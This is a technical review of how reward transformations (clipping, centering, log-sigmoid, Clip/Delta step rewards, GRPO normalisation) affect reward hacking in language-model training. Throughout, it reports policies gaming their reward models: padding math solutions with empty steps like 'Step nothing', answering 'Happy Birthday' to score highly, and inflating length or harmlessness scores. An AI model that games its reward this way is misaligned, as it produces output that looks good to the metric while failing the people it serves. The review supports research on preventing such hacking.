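Wang and colleagues did not test clipped rewards. Their closest comparison is the uncentered log-sigmoid, which resembles a reward ceiling at a score of 0 for every prompt. Its failure fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a low threshold can hinder learning. But zero has no special meaning on a Bradley–Terry scale, and Wang and colleagues tried no other constant. The experiment therefore shows that a badly placed common limit does harm, but not that the limit must vary by prompt, since a well-chosen constant might have recovered much of the gain. Fu and colleagues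 later found that centered sigmoids also beat uncentered ones, and that the centered log-sigmoid (LSC) ended training well ahead of a running clip but behind the centered sigmoid.

### Why a sum of LSC rewards acts like "and"

Developers often want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and train a reward model for each property. They usually combine the two scores in a weighted sum, which lets a very high score on one property make up for a poor score on the other.

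LSC rewards add up differently because they are logarithms of probabilities. If the two judgments are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability that a response is good on both properties is the product of the two separate probabilities, and its logarithm is

log σ(r₁ − r₁₀) + log σ(r₂ − r₂₀)

where r₁₀ and r₂₀ are the reference scores for the two properties. Neither term can exceed 0, so no amount of helpfulness can lift the total above the harmlessness term.

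Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, and the second with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores, measured from the references, add up to about 4.39 for both responses, so training on the raw sum favours neither. If the two judgments are independent, the probabilities of beating the reference on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45. Training on the LSC sum with γ = 1 therefore multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by about 1.8, compared with the starting model. The first response would still be favoured if the judgments were as strongly linked as possible, because the probabilities would then be 0.9 and 0.45.

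In the experiments on combined rewards, a response won only if T5-XXL scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. For the raw sum, the researchers tried nine weightings and reported the best, which makes it a reasonably strong baseline. They tested the rewards with PPO and with best-of-k sampling, which draws k responses (up to 191) from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest combined reward.

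Best-of-k is useful because it involves no training. With a single reward, LSC and the raw score would always pick the same response, since they rank a prompt's responses identically. With two rewards the rankings can differ, so any gain must come from how the rewards combine. LSC outperformed the raw sum in best-of-k, and also under PPO at small KL distances, where a policy has had little chance to hack. At large KL distances the raw sum's performance declined and the gap grew much wider, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. They found more severe hacking when training on the sum of raw scores than when training on one reward. The policy pushed its harmlessness score very high, then exploited the helpfulness reward model even more to keep that score up.

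A later experiment suggests that the steep part of such a curve can matter more than the flat part. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. Their best setting doubled harmlessness scores below 0 and replaced each score r above 0 with log(r + 1), which grows slowly but has no upper limit. The baseline added the two raw scores with equal weight. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as judge and ties excluded, the new policy beat the baseline in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

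When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the flattening above 0, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they removed the doubling below 0, helpfulness fell sharply because the model began giving evasive answers. Doubling the penalty for harmful answers also gives harmlessness more weight in the sum, and they tested only one weighting of the raw scores for comparison, so changing the weights alone may produce some of the gain.

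### Contrastive rewards: centering without a bound

Shen and colleagues' contrastive reward is r minus the mean score of k reference responses, which they sample from the starting model before PPO begins. They used Llama 7B for both the policy and the reward model, with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and responses of up to 512 tokens. They trained on the Anthropic conversations, summaries of Reddit posts, and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU).

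GPT-4 compared pairs of responses in both orders. Where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided. Two public reward models, UltraRM-13B and PairRM, also scored larger samples of 200 to 500 prompts. These are the results against ordinary PPO:

| Test set | Wins minus losses, GPT-4 alone | Wins minus losses, with human judgments | UltraRM win rate | PairRM win rate |
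|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 11.0 | 17.7 | 54.4% (both Anthropic sets) | 77.2% (both Anthropic sets) |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 9.8 | 23.0 | as above | as above |
| Reddit summaries | 27.0 | 28.0 | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| PKU safety | 7.1 | 6.1 | 51.8% | 76.3% |

Contrastive rewards come out ahead in every entry, but the sizes of the margins are unreliable. The Anthropic and Reddit comparisons used only about 100 prompts each, so the margins from human judgments have standard errors of roughly 7 to 9 points. The percentages used to calculate the 28.0 add up to 103, and the helpfulness margin listed as 23.0 is 18.5 in the paper's ablation. The results from the two reward models also conflict. In the PairRM comparisons, the contrastive policy beats ordinary PPO more often than it beats the starting model on all three datasets, which suggests that PPO made the model worse. But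 the average UltraRM score is higher for PPO than for the starting model on all three.

Shen and colleagues also varied the number of reference responses. Going from one reference to five raised the margin of contrastive rewards over PPO from 2.9 to 18.5 points on helpfulness and from 3.0 to 28.0 on summaries. They explain that a single sample is a noisy estimate of how well the starting model does on a prompt. On harmlessness there was no steady trend, with margins of 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7 for one, three and five references. Contrastive rewards also tended to raise scores most on prompts where the starting model had scored poorly.

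Shen and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct for the benchmark tests. The contrastive policy scored 6.90 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and PPO scored 6.88, which is no real difference. On a set of adversarial prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with the contrastive policy and 11.6% with PPO. A model that refuses more often would also do well on that test, and the researchers reported no check for needless refusals.

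None of these results measures reward hacking directly. Shen and colleagues did not publish response lengths or a curve of proxy against gold reward during training. They also chose the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, so they could have selected a policy that had started to hack.

### Why centering helped in one study and not in the other

The experiment by Shen and colleagues changed more than the zero point. They found that centering made the rewards smaller, so they multiplied each centered reward by

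λ = running mean of raw scores / running mean of centered scores

Suppose raw scores average 4 and centered scores average 1. Then λ is 4, and a one-point gap between two responses becomes a four-point gap. For the ideal policy, this is equivalent to cutting the KL coefficient to a quarter. λ also depends on the reward model's arbitrary offset, so adding 10 to every raw score would raise λ from 4 to 14. The contrastive policies may therefore have been much freer to move away from the starting model than the PPO policies, and the researchers did not compare them at equal KL distance.

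They also removed a standard step that divides rewards by their running standard deviation, because it slowed learning. They don't make clear whether the PPO baseline kept this step. If it did, some of the gain came from removing it.

Their theoretical case for centering is not convincing either. They analyse a reward that is either 0 or 1 and argue that the contrastive version shrinks on prompts where the reward model often errs, which would reduce the influence of unreliable scores. But raw scores shrink in the same way. If the reward model mistakes a bad response for a good one with probability c₀ and a good one for a bad one with probability c₁, the expected raw reward is

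c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(the response is truly good)

The factor 1 − c₀ − c₁ already reduces the gap between a better and a worse response. Subtracting a reference score changes only the constant part.

Centering can still help PPO in practice because the critic no longer has to learn each prompt's offset. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) suggests that it may also help through its interaction with ratio clipping. The paper shows that subtracting a fixed baseline for each prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged when there is no ratio clipping. With ratio clipping, the subtraction can make a positive advantage negative, which changes the limit that applies to the update.

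*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduces AdvPO, a method that penalises uncertain rewards, and tests it against ordinary PPO and against PPO with an unbounded reference subtraction. The researchers did not report a direct comparison between the two PPO versions, but AdvPO's margins over each give indirect evidence about centering. On the Anthropic data, AdvPO's margin was 11 points over ordinary PPO and 10 over the centered version, so centering seems to have made little difference. On Reddit summaries, the margins were 57 and 16, which suggests that centering helped a lot.

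Wang and colleagues' null result comes from the cleaner test of centering, because they changed nothing else and compared policies by KL distance. But they tested only helpfulness and trained every policy to convergence, which gave the critic plenty of time to learn each prompt's offset. If centering only makes early learning faster or steadier, its benefit could disappear by then but still matter to someone who trains for a single pass over the data.

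## Clipping step-by-step rewards in mathematical reasoning (Gao and colleagues, October 2024)

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, studied reward models that score every step of a solution to a mathematics problem. In the experiments described so far, the reward model scored each response once, after the last token. (This is not the Gao who led the 2022 work on overoptimization.) When PPO added up the step scores, the policy learned to write long strings of empty steps, and its accuracy fell to less than half that of the starting model. The researchers tried two ways of bounding the total, called Clip and Delta. Both prevented the collapse, but Clip alone did no better on the main accuracy measure than a reward that simply checks the final answer.

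### How adding up step scores rewards padding

A program can check the final answer to many mathematics problems, so training can use a success reward, which the policy receives only for a correct answer. The check is accurate, but it can't identify which step of a wrong solution caused the error. A process reward model is meant to help with this by scoring each new step between 0 and 1, given the question and the solution so far.

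Gao and colleagues trained their step-level reward model on automatic labels. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct generated 16 solutions to each training question. For each step, the same model then made eight attempts to finish the solution from that point, and the step was labeled correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The label measures only whether the model can still solve the problem after that step, so a step that adds nothing will often be labeled correct.

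For a solution with K steps, the total reward before the KL penalty is

5C + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and r_k is the score of step k. No score is negative, so extra steps almost always raise the total. Six extra steps scored 0.95 earn more than a correct answer.

In the paper's example, the problem is to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained policy began with steps such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Establish formula" (0.96), without stating a pattern or a formula. Near the end, the steps were "Step ready", "Step nothing" and an emoji, with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The total was 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps even if it includes the 5 points for a correct answer.

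The process reward model scored the opening steps wrongly but correctly gave the last ones low scores. Those low scores were still above zero, so the last steps added to the total reward. A more accurate reward model would therefore have slowed the padding without removing the incentive for it.

### The Clip and Delta formulas

Clip replaces each step score with

min(r_k − η, 0)

where η is a constant threshold. A step that scores above η earns nothing, and a step below η loses points, so no number of steps can raise the total above zero. Clip amounts to a reward ceiling at η followed by subtracting η. The subtraction is essential, because a ceiling alone would still give up to η points for every extra step.

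Delta replaces each score with a difference between adjacent steps:

- r_k − r_{k+1} for every step before the second-to-last
- r_{K−1} for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, which has the success reward to guide it

In the sum, every score except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁

The total process reward is thus the first step's score, however long the solution is.

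As an illustration, take a four-step solution with scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.90, and insert 100 filler steps before the last step. With η = 0.7, the totals without the success reward are:

| Process reward | Original solution | With 100 fillers scored 0.95 | With 100 fillers scored 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 3.20 | 98.20 | 15.20 |
| Ceiling at 0.7 without subtraction | 2.70 | 72.70 | 14.70 |
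| Clip | −0.10 | −0.10 | −58.10 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Clip gives zero reward to filler that the reward model scores highly and a negative reward to filler that it scores poorly. Delta gives the same total in all three cases. When Gao and colleagues combined the two, they clipped the scores before taking differences.

Delta's constant total protects against padding less than it seems to. PPO credits a step only with the rewards that arrive from that step onwards. Delta subtracts r_k from the reward for step k − 1, so step k keeps its full score, as the paper's appendix also derives. Without discounting, the return from any step before the last is that step's score plus the success reward, while the return from the last step is only the success reward. So wherever the policy could finish, writing another filler step scored 0.95 still gives a return 0.95 higher than finishing, if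 the answer comes out the same. Delta does stop filler scores from accumulating, since 99 later fillers no longer add to the return of the first.

The KL penalty may have limited that remaining incentive. Its coefficient was 0.1, so if the starting model writes a filler step with probability 1 in 100,000, a policy that always writes it receives a penalty of about 1.15.

The reverse subtraction, r_k − r_{k−1}, would reward a step for raising the score and give nothing to filler that leaves it unchanged. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe Delta as rewarding incremental progress, which fits the reverse order better than the published formula.

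Clip, by contrast, has the side effect of favouring solutions with fewer steps, because a step can lose process reward but never gain any. Only the success reward trains the policy to include the steps a solution needs.

### Tests on padded solutions

Before training with the new rewards, Gao and colleagues checked them on solutions that they had padded themselves. In the example they print, a boy wants to keep at least half of his 220 baseball cards and divide the rest equally among five brothers. They padded correct solutions in three ways:

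- adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end"
- repeating a step from the middle
- repeating the final sentence, which gives the answer

They then compared each padded solution's return with the original's. They also tested two older remedies: dividing the step scores by the number of steps, and subtracting a penalty for each step.

With raw scores, adding nonsense steps or repeating middle steps greatly raised the return. The length penalty failed on the same two tests. A penalty for each step removes the incentive to add filler only if it exceeds the filler's score. With a penalty of 0.2, a filler step scored 0.95 would still add 0.75 to the return. On the third test, both older remedies gave the padded solution the higher return once it had enough repetitions. Clip and Delta limited the returns from nonsense steps and repeated middle steps, and under Clip the return fell as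 the padding grew.

These tests show whether a reward favours three known kinds of padding. They can't show what else a policy might discover during training.

### Results on the smallest model

The main comparison used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each PPO run made up to five passes over the training questions. Greedy accuracy is measured by always choosing the most probable next token, and sampled accuracy by drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities.

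| Training reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success + learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success + raw step scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success + normalized step scores, after two passes | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success + normalized step scores, after five passes | 12.36 | 12.84 |
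| Success + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Raw step scores ruined the policy within a single pass, even with the success reward still included. Normalizing the scores delayed the failure, but accuracy dropped sharply from the third pass. Normalization does not limit the total reward, so a step that scores above average can still earn a positive reward each time the policy repeats it. The learned score for the whole solution did no harm but had no visible benefit, probably because the success reward already depends on whether the answer is correct.

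After five passes, Clip and Delta were both close to the success reward or above it. Their gap of about 19 points over raw scores is far too large to be chance. It is much less certain whether they improve on the success reward, because Clip alone was 0.28 points lower on greedy accuracy and the best combination was 0.86 points higher.

Nearly all the greedy scores are multiples of 0.02, which fits a test set of 5,000 problems. At 30.58% accuracy, the standard error of one score is then

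√(0.3058 × 0.6942 / 5000) ≈ 0.65 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 0.92 points. Testing both policies on the same problems reduces it. If exactly one of the two policies succeeds on a fifth of the problems, the standard error is about 0.63 points, so a gain of 0.86 could still be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues report no seeds or error bars, so these figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. A separate experiment gives a rough idea of how much ordinary training choices matter. With the success reward alone, a batch of 2,048 questions with four solutions each gave 30.66% greedy accuracy, almost the same as Delta's 30.68% with a batch of 1,024 questions and eight solutions each.

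The evidence for better sampled accuracy is stronger. All three bounded rewards raised it by 0.9 to 1.4 points, and none of the five batch settings tried with the success reward alone exceeded 27.05%. The results for the three bounded rewards are too close to rank.

The researchers also don't publish the threshold η they used or a comparison of several values. They advise choosing it so that most steps receive 0. Chen and colleagues had found that, with whole-response scores, a badly chosen threshold could stop learning. A threshold near 1 would make Clip penalise almost every step, and one near 0 would leave almost nothing except the success reward. The result therefore shows that clipping step scores can work at some threshold, but not how easily another team would find one.

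### Six models on MATH and GSM8K

Gao and colleagues then applied the combination of Clip and Delta to six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They did not test Clip alone on the other five. The MATH results, with greedy accuracy before the slash and sampled accuracy after it, were:

| Starting model | Before training | Success reward | Success + Clip and Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.90 / 16.79 | 30.58 / 27.05 | 31.44 / 28.20 |
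| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 69.98 / 64.51 | 70.26 / 66.29 | 70.94 / 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.00 / 72.05 | 76.34 / 74.22 | 76.78 / 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.54 / 48.27 | 60.14 / 56.39 | 60.54 / 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.30 / 72.09 | 76.42 / 73.12 | 76.00 / 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.30 / 52.76 | 83.16 / 79.95 | 83.38 / 81.22 |

Adding the bounded step rewards raised sampled accuracy on all six models, by 1.2 points on average. If the method had no effect, all six models would improve by chance about once in 64 trials. Greedy accuracy rose on five models and fell on one, with an average gain of 0.36 points. On Qwen2-7B, adding the step rewards raised greedy accuracy by 0.40 points, less than the 1.08 points gained by increasing the batch from 1,024 to 4,096 questions with the success reward.

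Step rewards contributed little to the largest gain over a starting model, 28.46 points of sampled accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model often produced strange characters when sampled, and training on the success reward alone raised its accuracy by 27.19 points.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the step rewards raised sampled accuracy by 0 to 0.83 points. The researchers also gave each model 16 attempts at every MATH problem and measured the share it solved at least once. The step rewards changed that share by only −0.18 to +0.44 points. They seem to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, rather than able to solve many new ones.

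### Minimums and averages in place of sums

Later researchers mostly changed how training combines the step scores. In their surveys, Liu and colleagues class Clip and Delta as reward shaping, while Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, treat them as remedies for a bias towards length. Neither group tested the two mechanisms again.

Both also discuss Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), who in *Stop Summation* blame the sum itself and replace it with a minimum. In their method, the return for each step up to the worst one is the lowest score in the solution, and steps after the worst one have a return of zero. They approximate this by multiplying each score r_k by the weight

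exp(−r_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(−r_j/T), with T = 0.1

which puts most of the weight on the lowest scores. The exact minimum in the earlier four-step example is 0.60, and it stays at 0.60 after adding 100 fillers scored 0.95.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. When they summed the step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding answer checks did not prevent the collapse. When they used the lowest step score instead of the sum, training on step scores alone reached an average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for answer checks alone.

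Even so, bounding the return didn't solve the problem permanently. At about step 270, the policy trained on step scores alone began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right and can't detect that no further steps will follow. Cheng and colleagues saw such hacking in every run that relied only on step scores.

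Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the best average, 53.3%. This is five points higher than with answer checks alone, but it overstates the gain because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems.

An average also has an upper limit, but padding can still raise it. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) gives the usual formula for mixing an average of M step scores with a correctness reward:

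(λ/M) · Σ r_k + (1 − λ) · C

In the four-step example, adding 100 filler steps that each score 0.95 raises the average from 0.80 to 0.94. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the step average and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The policy learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps, and the step count rose throughout training. With other reward designs that had no step penalty, solutions instead shrank to a single step.

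*Beyond Correctness* (2025) directly compares outcome rewards with and without averaged step scores. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy was 37.2% with outcome rewards alone and 35.3% with the step scores added. Adding the scores also made responses grow uncontrollably, with verbose, repetitive steps. Accuracy reached 40.2% when the researchers used the process reward model only to choose training examples. Liu and colleagues describe this method as keeping correct solutions with high step scores and wrong solutions with low ones. The policy then has less opportunity to exploit the scores, because they are no longer part of the reward.

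Bounding the total reward can also be less effective than other kinds of normalization. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) compared rescaling the sum of step rewards to between 0 and 1 with normalizing step and outcome rewards together, and the joint normalization performed best. Unbounded sums are still used. For example, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of step probabilities plus a correctness reward.

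### Rewarding progress, and limits on step rewards

A simple calculation explains why the zero point matters so much. If a policy can repeat a step worth r forever, and each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the loop is worth r/(1 − γ). *Reasoning without Regret* (2025) derives a corresponding limit on step rewards,

r < (1 − γ)(V − ε)

where V is the value of reaching the goal and ε is the shortfall one is willing to accept. With V = 5, γ = 0.99 and ε near 0, a step can earn at most about 0.05. With γ = 1 the limit is zero, which is the ceiling that Clip imposes. Real training caps response length, so loops can't run forever, but the example with more than 140 steps shows that they can run long enough to do damage.

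Other researchers reward only progress towards the answer. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a step is rewarded only if it raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer above its level after every earlier step. Repeating a step earns nothing, and the total reward can't exceed the overall rise in log-probability. Setlur (2025) reports in *Rewarding Progress* that online reinforcement learning was six times as sample-efficient with progress rewards as with a learned outcome reward. That comparison doesn't show that progress rewards beat exact answer checks, the stronger baseline that Gao and colleagues used.

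Removing every incentive to pad can mean giving up much of the step-level credit. *Cliff* (2026) rewards the valid opening of a wrong solution and derives how small that reward must be so that a model never gains by lengthening the opening. The limit was so low that the researchers set the reward to zero in their main experiments. They add that lengthening a valid opening is hacking only when the extra text is padding, so the strict limit also removes credit for genuine reasoning.

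*ProcessThinker* (2026) reports a more favourable result for averaging step scores. It scores each point in a solution by how often the model can finish correctly from there, averages those scores, and limits the number of steps. Average accuracy on four video-reasoning benchmarks was 59.7% with this reward and 57.6% with a reward for final-answer correctness alone. The scores are based on checked answers rather than a learned reward model, so there is less error for the model in training to exploit.

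Agents that use tools can exploit step rewards in the same way. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports process rewards that kept rising while task success peaked and then fell, and training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't help. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Its process reward rose after update 30 while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then lowered the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. This reduced the hacking, but the agent's average score on three types of task was 0.568, barely above the 0.559 with outcome rewards alone.

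## Training without a critic, and later tests of clipped and bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues suspect that large rewards cause much of their harm by disrupting PPO's critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic, so it can be used to test that explanation. Several of the transformations that behave differently under PPO are also exactly equivalent under GRPO.

### How GRPO turns scores into advantages

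For each prompt, the policy samples a group of N responses, and the reward model scores each one. Every token in response i then receives the same advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/s

where μ is the mean score of the group and s is its standard deviation, √(Σ(rᵢ − μ)²/N). The group mean takes over the critic's job of estimating how well the policy usually does on the prompt. The update then uses the advantages as PPO does, including the ratio clipping.

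Fu and colleagues give a short proof that linear changes to the scores have no effect. Replace each score r by ar + b, with a > 0. The mean becomes aμ + b and the deviation becomes as, so the new advantage is

(arᵢ + b − aμ − b)/(as) = (rᵢ − μ)/s = Aᵢ

The constants a and b must be the same for all responses in a group, but they can differ from prompt to prompt. Subtracting a reference score therefore has no effect under GRPO, nor does the multiplier that Shen and colleagues applied to their centered rewards. Mean–standard-deviation and min–max rescaling also have no effect, provided their running statistics stay fixed while the group is scored. Clips, ceilings, the centered sigmoid (PAR) and LSC are not linear, so they can still change the advantages.

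GRPO's usual objective subtracts the KL penalty as a term separate from the advantage. Doubling all the scores therefore doesn't weaken the penalty, although it would if the penalty were part of the reward.

The division also evens out the influence of different prompts, because the squared advantages average exactly 1 within any group whose scores are not all equal. Under PPO, a bounded reward shifts training away from prompts on which the policy already beats the reference easily. GRPO largely cancels that shift by rescaling each group's rewards to the same spread.

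*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO can't correct the reward model's ranking, because a response with a higher score always gets a higher advantage within its group. The reward transformations have the same limitation.

### A ceiling and a sigmoid inside one group

Suppose five responses have scores of 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and training applies a reward ceiling of 5:

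| Raw score | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from raw scores | −1.58 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 1.21 |
| Reward with a ceiling of 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advantage with the ceiling | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The clipped rewards have a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so a reward of 3 becomes (3 − 4.6)/0.8 = −2 and a reward of 5 becomes (5 − 4.6)/0.8 = 0.5. Training on the clipped rewards therefore makes the response that scored 5 more probable, by the same amount as the response that scored 9, whereas training on the raw scores makes it less probable.

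The advantages don't depend on how far the worst response falls below the ceiling. If it had scored 4.9 instead of 3, they would still be −2 and 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the smaller gap. If all five scores exceed 5, every reward is clipped to 5 and the standard deviation is zero. GRPO code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so all the advantages are zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the policy update.

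The centered sigmoid almost never produces exact ties. Suppose the reference score is 2 and the responses score 6 to 10:

| Raw score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage from raw scores | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Centered sigmoid | 0.9820 | 0.9933 | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 |
| GRPO advantage from the sigmoid | −1.88 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Sigmoid minus its group mean, without division | −0.012 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

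The five sigmoid rewards differ by less than 0.02, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation of 0.0065, which multiplies every gap by about 150. The highest and lowest advantages are then 2.70 apart, compared with 2.83 for raw scores, so this prompt affects the policy about as strongly as it would without the bound. The sigmoid still flattens differences between high scores. The advantage of the response that scored 10 is only 0.09 above that of the response that scored 9, compared with 0.71 for raw scores, and most of the training pressure now falls on the worst response.

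LSC gives almost the same advantages as PAR in this group. When the probability p of beating the reference is close to 1, log p is close to p − 1, and the shift of 1 has no effect in GRPO. In a group far below the reference, LSC is nearly linear in the raw score, so it gives almost the same advantages as raw scores.

Some researchers use Dr.GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. This preserves the sigmoid's saturation. In the last row of the table, the advantages range from −0.012 to 0.005, whereas raw scores would give advantages from −2 to 2. The same bounded reward can therefore have very different effects under GRPO and Dr.GRPO.

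### Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with both PPO and GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions and rated responses. For GRPO, they sampled five responses per prompt and compared raw, mean–standard-deviation, min–max and PAR rewards. They didn't test a clipped reward with GRPO, so these runs can't show whether the running clip, which ended in collapse under PPO, would have done better without a critic.

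Raw, mean–standard-deviation and min–max rewards produced similar proxy-reward curves, as the proof predicts. These three linear versions are mathematically equivalent, so any differences between their curves come from chance or implementation details. PAR did slightly better than raw scores late in training, but its lead counts as evidence only if it exceeds those differences. Fu and colleagues show the lead only as a curve, without a number or repeated runs.

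They saw no reward hacking with GRPO, even on raw scores. The win rate declined slightly late in training, but so did the proxy reward. By contrast, their PPO run on raw scores ended with a length-controlled win rate of 0.1%. They describe the GRPO result somewhat inconsistently, mentioning only a slight decline in the text but writing in the figure caption that PAR was better "before collapse".

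Fu and colleagues think GRPO was stable because it has no critic. That fits their account of PPO, but the two algorithms differ in other ways. GRPO also limits how much any one prompt can change the policy, which could slow reward hacking. Hacking began in their PPO runs at a proxy reward of about 6, so a GRPO run could also look safe because it stayed below that score. Comparing the algorithms at equal proxy reward and equal KL distance would help separate these explanations.

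One of their theoretical arguments for PAR does not depend on a critic. They prove that the centered sigmoid gives the least noisy policy gradient among all rewards whose average, for each response, equals the reward model's probability that the response beats the reference. The proof compares it with random versions of the sigmoid, such as a reward of 1 or 0 drawn with that probability. It doesn't compare PAR with raw or clipped scores, which generally have different averages. The proof is for a simple policy-gradient method without GRPO's division.

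### Reward hacking without a critic

In Chen and colleagues' ReMax runs, policies trained without a critic learned to write longer answers, which is an early reason to doubt that removing the critic prevents hacking. This may be compatible with the GRPO result, because Fu and colleagues' published PPO procedure subtracts 0.01 points for every token beyond 300 before it reshapes the reward. That is ten times the largest length penalty Chen and colleagues tried, although the two reward models have different scales. If the GRPO runs used the same penalty, their policies had much less opportunity to gain reward by writing longer answers.

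Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide stronger evidence because they used a gold reward. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with Dr.GRPO on raw scores. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold judge for the two smaller policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano did so for the two larger ones. The judge labelled the pairs used to train each proxy reward model and also scored the finished policies. These are the win rates against human-written responses, with standard deviations over three seeds:

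| Task and policy | Starting model | After Dr.GRPO on raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 ± 0.2% | 21.0 ± 5.4% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 ± 0.3% | 66.9 ± 3.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 ± 0.4% | 63.6 ± 6.5% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 ± 0.4% | 89.9 ± 2.3% |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 ± 0.7% | 26.9 ± 5.1% |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 ± 0.6% | 42.3 ± 4.0% |

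Training on raw scores greatly improved summaries for three of the four policies, but made both policies worse at following general instructions. The summarization run with Pythia 1B shows clear hacking despite its small net gain. Its gold reward peaked at a KL distance of about 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising. As the policy moved away from the starting model, the proxy's accuracy on its responses fell towards 50%, which is chance level. Changing the group size to 4 or 16 didn't help, and the final win rates were 26.2% and 23.2%.

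Ono and colleagues blame much of the hacking on advantages with the wrong sign, which make a bad response more probable or a good one less probable. Their remedy multiplies each advantage by

1 − ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖/|Aⱼ|

where hⱼ is the reward model's internal description of response j, h̄ is the group average of those descriptions, and ε sets how much error to allow for. A response gets little weight, or even negative weight, when a small change to the reward model's last layer would flip the sign of its advantage. This raised the Pythia 1B win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%, but made no real difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries (66.0% against 66.9%). They chose the settings for every method by gold win rate, which a developer without a gold reward couldn't do.

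They did not include a clipped or sigmoid reward in their main comparison. But they acknowledge that a large scoring error on one response can shift the group mean and flip the signs of the other responses' advantages, and a reward ceiling could reduce this effect. Suppose four ordinary responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a hacked one scores 20. The mean is 8.4, so training makes all four ordinary responses less probable. With a ceiling of 8, the mean is 6 and the response that scored 7 gets a positive advantage. The hacked response still gets the largest advantage, so the ceiling protects good answers but still leaves hacking rewarded. No published experiment appears to have tested this benefit with a gold reward.

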